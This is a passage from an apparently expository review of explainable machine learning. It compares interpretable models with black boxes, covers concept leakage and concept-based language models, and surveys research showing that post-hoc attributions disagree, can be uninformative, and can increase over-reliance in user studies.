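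Rudin's argument, which she presents as a theory that still needs support, makes it likely but not certain that an accurate simple model exists. A set of accurate models can contain billions of neural networks and no short formula. That seems especially likely for photographs and language, where individual raw inputs mean little. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may take more computing and expertise than training a black box.

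### What the accuracy figures show

The strongest evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The black boxes were random forests and LogitBoost, which combines many small trees.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
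|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions performed slightly better than both black-box models on pneumonia. On readmission it trailed LogitBoost by a negligible 0.0002. Logistic regression, the simplest readable model, performed worst on both tasks.

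The comparison leaves out neural networks. The 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them level with the additive model or slightly ahead. Part of logistic regression's disadvantage came from how experts had divided readings such as age into bands. The additive model scored about 0.01 lower with the same bands.

A 2018 contest gave a similar result. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model her team entered won a special prize.

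These results predate some of today's strongest methods for tables. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the accuracy of EBMs as comparable to that of XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. Even so, a small difference in accuracy can matter when a hospital screens a million people. The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. They can make predictions for a new table without being retrained. The same approach can also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits GAMformer as the first system to use it for additive models. GAMformer takes in the whole table and estimates all the curves in one pass.

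For tabular data, the default should be to try an additive model first and use a black box only if it performs better. Interpretable models work less well on images and text. In recognizing letters, for example, Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree was much less accurate than the neural network it was trained to imitate. For such data, most researchers keep a neural network and try to make part of it readable.

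### Prototypes and concepts

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Rudin describes one, called "This looks like that", which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues. During training, the network selects typical patches for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph it finds the patch most similar to each prototype and computes

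score for a class = Σⱼ wⱼ × similarity to prototype j

The user sees the matching patches side by side, with their similarity scores and weights. The model computes its prediction from these numbers, so they aren't reconstructed afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from, although they are harder to train.

Only the last step of a prototype network is readable. Ordinary network layers still compute how similar two patches are. If the display pairs two birds' heads, the user will assume that the network compared their markings, but it may have responded to the lighting or a blurred background. A prototype network used on chest X-rays could match two patches because both contain a chest tube, and the display would not identify the tube as the reason.

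A concept bottleneck model addresses this by naming what the network looks for. It works in two stages:

image x → concepts c → prediction y

The first stage might estimate whether an X-ray shows fluid, collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The second stage receives only those estimates and often just computes their weighted sum. Training penalizes errors in both the concept estimates and the final prediction, so someone has to label the concepts in the training data. A radiologist who disagrees with one estimate can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

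A concept may carry information that its label doesn't describe. Suppose the network outputs 0.80 for "collapsed lung" when the image contains a chest tube and 0.85 when it doesn't. Both figures look like ordinary confidence scores to the radiologist, but the second stage can use the difference to detect the tube. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Changing the concept's value still changes the output exactly as the weights predict, but the concept's name doesn't accurately describe what the value represents.

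Training the second stage on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates stops training from rewarding leakage, but the second stage then doesn't learn to handle errors in those estimates. Other designs add an unlabelled channel for information the concepts leave out, which recovers accuracy but makes part of the model impossible to interpret. This trade-off is hard to avoid because any useful information outside the list of concepts must either be lost or pass through unlabelled.

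### Does attention explain anything?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain numbers that look like a ready-made explanation. An attention layer computes

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the content at position i, such as a word, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Ras and colleagues list attention among the intrinsic methods. The weights do take part in the calculation, and a program can draw them as a heat map at no extra cost.

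However, a large weight does not always mean a large effect. Suppose one layer gives the valve reading a weight of 0.9 and the pressure reading a weight of 0.1. If the valve's content is 0 and the pressure's is 9, the output is 0.9 and comes entirely from pressure, but the heat map would still highlight the valve. In the later layers of a deep network, the content at one word's position also includes information from other words, so a weight on "not" may reflect the phrase around it.

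In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that these alternative weights were artificial because Jain and Wallace had changed them separately for each input, while a trained network has to produce its weights by one procedure for all inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

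The two sides of the debate over attention weights partly meant different things by "explanation". Attention weights accurately record how a layer mixed its inputs, but they do not show how much each input mattered to the final answer, which is how an operator or doctor will read them. If they are used to show that, they need the same checks as any other heat map.

### When a readable model is too long to read

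The additive model for hospital readmission had 4,456 terms. Each was a simple graph, but nobody could study them all, so Caruana and colleagues printed the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of being readmitted. That patient's six largest terms all concerned drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and a doctor could easily form a coherent account of the patient's case from them.

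Those six terms add up to 1.54 in log odds, only a third of the roughly 4.7 needed to move from the average patient's risk to 93%. The other two thirds come from terms the doctor did not see. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, which is still a lot to read at a bedside. The full list is exact, unlike a SHAP chart, but a shortened list is only a summary.

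Decision trees can also grow too long to read, as Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers did. "Interpretable" should therefore describe a particular model for a particular reader, not a whole class of models.

Some tasks may have no readable model of any length. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies to Rudin that large language models (LLMs) have ended the choice between a black box and a readable model in many fields, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the LLM only to handle language. For a benefits claim, it would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then determine whether the claimant is eligible, and an LLM would put the result into words.

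A claimant could then challenge a particular link or probability in the diagram. The proposal is still a design, with no test results, and Leonelli calls the step from text to variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads an income, the readable part will calculate correctly from the wrong number. Checking extracted facts against the documents is still much easier than checking a whole decision.

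### A language model with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build the readable part into the language model itself. They work for Guide Labs, which developed the model, Steerling-8B, and ran the study. The model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and writes by filling in blocks of hidden words.

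Just before a language model chooses a word, it holds a long list of numbers h, which summarises the text so far. Steerling's concept module splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, which range from broad subjects to tone. The second, u, is a weighted sum of 101,196 concepts that the model formed without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The score for each possible next word y is then

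score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is a list of numbers for that word. Every concept's contribution to the score is exact. To supply the labels, the company built a program that marked concepts in more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

The three parts add up to exactly h however badly the concepts describe it, because the remainder ε is defined as h − k − u. During training, the company randomly dropped ε to make the model rely on the concepts instead. By the company's measure, the concepts supplied 88% of the scores in the base model, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts and ignores whether each contribution raises or lowers the score. If named concepts add 5, unlabelled ones subtract 4.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the measure puts the concepts' share at 95%,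 although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 1.

Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder, ε, in their model. Removing it would have made a true bottleneck, but when they tried this on a smaller model, its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

To measure how the concept module affects performance, the researchers trained models of different sizes with and without it and fitted curves of error against computing power. They conclude that the module adds a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows, so the module makes up 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

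The evidence for a fixed offset covers a limited range. The budgets listed for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, although the paper refers to three orders of magnitude of computing. The largest budget for a model without concepts was 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used 760 times as much. The fitted curve predicted Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, which shows that the concept models scale predictably but not how much better an equally large model without concepts would have been.

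The company also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of peers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 (six models) | 11% |
| Tuned to follow instructions, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 (five models) | 26% |

The base model's results are close to the paper's summary of "within approximately 10%", and it beat two of its six peers, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B. The gap more than doubled in the version people would talk to, although the set of tests and peers also changed.

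Both gaps reflect more than the effect of making the model readable. The peers had more training, which makes the performance lost to readability look larger than it is. Madsen and colleagues also attribute part of Steerling's weakness to choices unrelated to the concepts, such as hiding too many words late in training and including too little mathematics and code. A second training stage repaired some of this damage. Tuning the model to follow instructions then made it more useful, but also nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unlabelled concepts.

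## Do post-hoc explanations tell the truth about the model?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

### Methods that disagree about one model

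The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee recalled a refused loan application for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in favour of approval. The interviewees did not mind differences in the numbers themselves, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

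Krishna and colleagues then measured how often explanation methods disagree. They ran six methods on models for tables, text and images: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. In these cases, one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

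On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the model 3x + y at x = 0.1 and y = 1, the gradient ranks x first (3 against 1), while the gradient times the input ranks y first (1 against 0.3). Both rankings are right, because x has the larger effect per unit but y contributed more to this output. The results on tabular data fit this explanation. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. If a display labels all these scores "importance", the user can't tell which kind it shows.

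Practitioners had no good way to choose between these methods. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Kernel SHAP was the most popular choice, but its popularity is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model.

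*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. This spares the user from choosing between conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still mislead. SHAP and integrated gradients gave identical figures for the alarm model, and neither showed that the alarm needs both high pressure and high temperature.

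### Equally accurate models with different explanations

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied one explanation method, SHAP, to different models. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

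In one census dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top three features for 99.5% of 200 people whom they placed in the same income category. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag logistic regression but not XGBoost, although both made the same predictions for these people.

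Two models can reach the same predictions from different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Their explanations can therefore differ without either being false. A SHAP chart may correctly explain why one model rated a defendant high-risk, but the defendant will probably read it as the reason he is high-risk, even though another equally accurate model could have given a different reason.

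The study probably overstates how much the type of model matters. Logistic regression was somewhat less accurate than the tree models (79% against 82–83%). The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampled Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so the software may account for part of the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. That gap was only 0.078 when the study used LIME for all models on five of the datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

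Its most striking result, perfect agreement within a model type, comes from comparing XGBoost models trained with different random seeds. XGBoost's default settings use hardly any randomness, so these models were nearly identical. Agreement between separately trained neural networks fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking survives retraining, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. In the plant records where the pressure and valve signs always match, one training run may produce a model that uses pressure and another a model that uses the valve. A faithful ranking would put pressure first for one model and the valve first for the other, so it would not be stable.

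One option is to average the scores over many models and report pressure and valve as tied. The result is stable, but it describes a collection of models rather than the one that runs the plant. Thackshanaramana suggests using several models as a check instead. If their rankings for a case had an average correlation above 0.7, a further model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. Below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time, and the study recommends not presenting any single explanation as definitive.

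### Why SHAP scores do not answer "what if?"

An operator who sees an explanation with +0.4 beside the temperature will probably expect cooling to reduce the risk. Suppose a model's only input is temperature, t, which runs from 0 (normal) to 1. Model A's risk score is 0.1 + 0.5t. Model B's risk score rises from 0.1 at t = 0 to 0.9 at t = 0.4, then falls by 0.1 for each further 0.1 increase in t.

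Both models score 0.5 at t = 0.8 and 0.1 at t = 0. With t = 0 as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients therefore attribute +0.4 to temperature in both models. Cooling from t = 0.8 to t = 0.7 lowers model A's score to 0.45 but raises model B's to 0.6.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

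SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For methods with these two properties, any attribution score is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case being explained. The proof holds the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it farther away, where the baseline lies, until the score takes the desired value. This requires a baseline that extends beyond the case's immediate neighbourhood and a type of model flexible enough to allow such changes, which neural networks usually are.

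Now suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as a risk that rises with temperature. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports its absence, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does just as well, with 0.5 for each.

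Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that SHAP fails on typical networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether each method's scores predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the feature made much difference. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

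SHAP divides up the difference from the baseline, as it is defined to do, but its scores can mislead when people use them for something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, because a model's output can be the same at the baseline and at the case yet change sharply in between.

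An alternative is to choose a specific question about the model and answer it by running the model repeatedly. In one example, an auditor checks whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs detect such a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is practical for a small model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing one specific change to the inputs still takes only one run, however many features the model has.

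### What does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of one case reveals about others. They assume the user knows the type of model and its output for one case. Many models fit that description, and an explanation can narrow them down. They call an explanation *informative* if, for a random sample of other cases, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of outputs that was possible before. This is a low bar, since learning about a tiny region around the case is enough.

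An explanation may rule out a few models without showing how the model behaves on other cases. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at one case rules out trees that split exactly there, but the remaining trees can still produce every pattern of outputs on other cases.

Günther and colleagues prove the following results for tables of data:

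| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is bounded and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit |

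The negative results have similar causes, because none of these explanations determines the model's output for another given case. A smooth function can bend immediately after the point where its slope is measured, so the slope is no guide to the output any distance away. A deep tree can put every other case in its own tiny leaf, with any output there, without changing the original case's SHAP scores. An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions, and the next case could be one of them. An ordinary counterfactual shows the model's decision at only one other point.

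Anchors with 100% precision are informative even for deep trees, because they describe a whole region in which the decision is known. Counterfactuals that are provably the nearest are also informative, because every closer input must get the original decision. However, the search programs that find counterfactuals usually cannot prove that they have found the nearest one.

Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. These results apply even to SHAP on additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. For these models, SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly, apart from the curve's average, so an explanation can be faithful and still reveal nothing certain about any other case.

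These results depend on a strict standard of certainty. An operator could reasonably use an anchor with 95% precision to predict the next alarm, but this definition doesn't count information that only makes a prediction probable. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for future work. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce the wildly irregular functions that the proofs rely on.

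The strict standard makes more sense in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If engineers cite an explanation as evidence about other inputs, they should also state a limit on the model's complexity, such as the depth of a tree or how fast the output can change, and show that the model stays within that limit. This assumes the supplier is honest, but whoever controls a model can also manipulate its explanations.

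### Two models that pass the same tests

A certifier who responds to these weaknesses by ignoring explanations and testing only the model's predictions can miss a serious fault, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*.

Suppose the alarm model gets a fourth input, d, from a flood sensor that reads 0 throughout the test data. Compare two versions:

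sound model = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.3ab

faulty model = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.3ab − 0.5d

As long as d is 0, the two models give identical scores. They therefore have the same accuracy, calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) and results on any other measure calculated from the test inputs, outputs and correct answers. More test data with d at 0 would not reveal a difference. When the plant floods, d becomes 1. If pressure and temperature are then both high, the faulty model gives a score of 0.4 and the alarm does not sound.

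The theorem guarantees such a pair for any chosen loss of accuracy in the field below 50 percentage points. A monitor that uses only the test results cannot do better than chance, because it flags the sound model exactly as often as the faulty one. A second theorem extends the result to a channel that varies slightly during testing. The two models' test results then differ a little, but the difference shrinks towards zero as the variation does.

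Shakhovska and colleagues detect the fault by comparing the model's gradients with those of a trusted reference model. The gradient for d is 0 in the reference model and −0.5 in the faulty one. Reading gradients requires access to the model's internals. They therefore conclude that nobody can certify a closed commercial model against this kind of failure before deployment unless the vendor lets an auditor inspect it.

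This existence proof uses one constructed pair of models, so it does not show that deployed models typically have such a channel. Shakhovska and colleagues do point to realistic counterparts, such as sensors that become active only under stress. Their detector also depends on the reference, because without one, an auditor who finds a weight of −0.5 on the flood sensor has to judge whether it belongs there.

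Many popular explanation methods would also miss this fault. SHAP gives d an attribution of zero if it fills in missing values from the test records, because d is 0 in all of them and in the case being explained. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline does the same. A tester who can choose the inputs could find the fault without looking inside the model, by setting d to 1 and seeing the model's score drop. The theorem does not cover this test because the test uses an input outside the test data. Testing this way is easy with four inputs, but with thousands, the fault may appear only for one combination. The plant could also use software that warns the operator whenever a sensor gives a reading that never occurred in testing.

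### Explanations with a proof

Another response to unreliable explanations is to demand ones that come with a mathematical guarantee. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, do this with a program called ViTaX, mainly for image classifiers. The user names a dangerous mistake, such as reading a Stop sign as a 60 kph speed limit. ViTaX then works as follows:

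1. Rank the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for "60 kph", using the gradient.
2. Take a group of pixels from the top of the ranking and allow each to change by up to a set amount, ε.
3. Calculate bounds on the network's scores over all the images this allows.
4. Check that the lowest possible score for "Stop" is above the highest possible score for "60 kph".
5. Repeat with larger or smaller groups to find the largest one that passes.

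The user learns that the network will still rank "Stop" above "60 kph" even if any or all of these pixels change by up to ε each.

The alarm model allows a similar guarantee if a and b can vary continuously. Starting from 1, suppose each can fall by up to 0.4. The score rises with both, so its lowest value is at a = b = 0.6:

0.1 + 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.108 = 0.508

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the alarm sounds for every combination in that range.

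Unlike a SHAP score, such a guarantee describes exactly how the model behaves over a stated range, but that range is narrow. It covers one image, one group of pixels and one wrong answer, so the network might still classify the image as a third sign, such as "No Passing". It also holds only if all the other pixels stay the same, so it covers practically no other photograph of the same sign.

Viewers used to heat maps will also misread the highlighted pixels as the reason for the decision. The proof shows only that the network tolerates changes to these pixels, so a more robust network can have a larger highlighted area. Wang and colleagues say studies with expert users are still needed.

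ViTaX took about 12 seconds per image for handwritten digits and 47 seconds for traffic signs. VeriX, an earlier formal method, took about 700 and 1,536 seconds, respectively. Wang and colleagues recommend ViTaX mainly for offline analysis.

The largest network they tested had 693,802 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts, has more than 10,000 times as many. For the more complex networks they tested, they switched to the CP-Star solver, based on *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025). CP-Star runs the network on a sample of inputs and derives bounds that hold only with a stated probability, so the guarantee could miss a failure as rare as the one in the cart-pole tree.

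### Finding faults with imperfect explanations

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can make the more modest claim that an explanation doesn't have to be reliable to help an engineer find a fault. Even critics accept this. Günther and colleagues call explanations a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a large group from universities and companies, also grant in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the tools help with debugging. But they want the field to stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact and have experts verify the models' outputs instead.

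Explanations led researchers to faults in the newsgroup classifier, the molecule network and the diabetes model. In each case the explanation only raised a suspicion, which the researchers confirmed by examining the data or the model. If the suspicion had been wrong, they would have lost some time.

Published successes leave out the faults that nobody found. In a test very close to this kind of fault-finding, Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether scores reveal that a model is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. In Katakam's benchmark, SHAP also assigned much of the credit to irrelevant features. An engineer who works through the top-ranked features may therefore make many useless checks and still miss the fault.

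The greater danger is treating a clean explanation as evidence that the model has no fault. If a heat map for a chest X-ray does not highlight the chest tube, the network may still be using the tube. An engineer can check by editing the tube out of the image and running the network again.

Verifying outputs, as Afroogh and colleagues propose, can also miss faults. Experts who compared the alarm model's outputs with events in the plant would not discover the flood-sensor fault until the first flood. An engineer who looked at the gradients beforehand would see −0.5 beside a sensor that had never been active, and could switch it on to test its effect.

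## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An engineer can spend days following up a suspicious feature score, but a doctor or plant operator often has to decide quickly whether to act on the model's advice about one case. Designers add explanations partly in the hope that these users will notice when the advice is wrong.

Studies of whether explanations help people often mix three outcomes. *Trust* is how much people rely on a model, or say they would. *Understanding* is how well they can predict what it will do. The third is whether their final decision is correct. Suppose a model sounds an alarm because a broken sensor reports high pressure, and the display explains the alarm with "pressure: +0.45". The operator may trust the alarm more because of the explanation, and may correctly predict that it will sound again at the same reading, but still shut down a healthy plant. The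 explanation is faithful, since the model did respond to the pressure reading, but it doesn't show that the reading was false.

### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction from a linear model. Some people also saw the model's weights. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

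In the first experiment, 1,000 of the 1,250 participants had a model to help them. They guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model (0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people with the eight-feature black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

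The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, almost as much as its entire 726 square feet. People who could see these weights corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

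The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The measure of how far people followed the model runs from 0, for someone who ignores it, to 1, for someone who adopts its figure. It did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In the fourth experiment, seeing the weights again did harm, but the harm essentially vanished when people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

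Unfaithful explanations can't account for these results, because the participants saw the model's actual weights. Seeing the weights did help the researchers, who noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used it to choose apartments that the model would misprice. The researchers were looking for faults, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Researchers can measure it by recording people's decisions before and after they see the advice, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does with people who monitor drones for cyberattacks. Good advice should lead people who start out wrong to change their minds. If people who start out right also give up their answers when the AI disagrees, they are over-relying on it.

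In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to look for over-reliance. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a chance to correct the other. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words chosen by LIME or a short argument written by a person.

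On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the chosen answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

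An average can hide this. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

change in accuracy = p × gain when the AI is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong

If the AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a loss of more than five points when it is wrong. A trial that reports only overall accuracy could therefore find no effect even though people had become much worse at catching the AI's errors, which may be the cases that matter most in safety work.

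An explanation can increase over-reliance because it usually supports only one answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opens positively and ends negatively. If the display highlights only the positive sentence, a reader may stop there. Highlighting evidence for both answers seemed to weaken this effect in a pilot study. The researchers then showed the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

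### Clinicians and a biased model

In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch a faulty model this way. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each a cause.

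The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing what the model had responded to. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

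| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

The heat maps did contain a warning, since they highlighted features related to age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To heed it, a clinician had to notice these features, recognize that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and discard the advice instead of assuming that the model had found something subtle. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

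### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Jabbour and colleagues varied the model, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the explanation to find out how much its faithfulness affects understanding (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026). They used a simulated AI with an exactly known rule, which sorted wavy curves into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made that stretch hard to find by eye.

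A heat map marked the stretch, but for some of the 200 participants the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would score 50%.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Average score | Participants who could name the pattern |
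|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70%, participants did little better than guessing, and shifting the heat map further made no meaningful difference. The gap between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. Since every group saw a heat map, the study can't show whether the shifted maps misled people or just gave them nothing to learn from.

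Of the 51 participants who saw perfect heat maps, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Some participants across the study described only the highlighted area and never mentioned the curve beneath it.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55%, where participants were close to guessing, 37% still agreed. People's ratings of the explanations had little or no correlation with their scores, except when the heat maps were perfect. So if operators say in a survey that an explanation helped them understand the model, that is weak evidence that it did.

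We don't know where real explanation methods fall on this scale. Katakam's benchmark used a different measure, but SHAP assigned importance to irrelevant features in it, which suggests that some explanations in use may be too inaccurate to teach people much.

### Averages over many experiments

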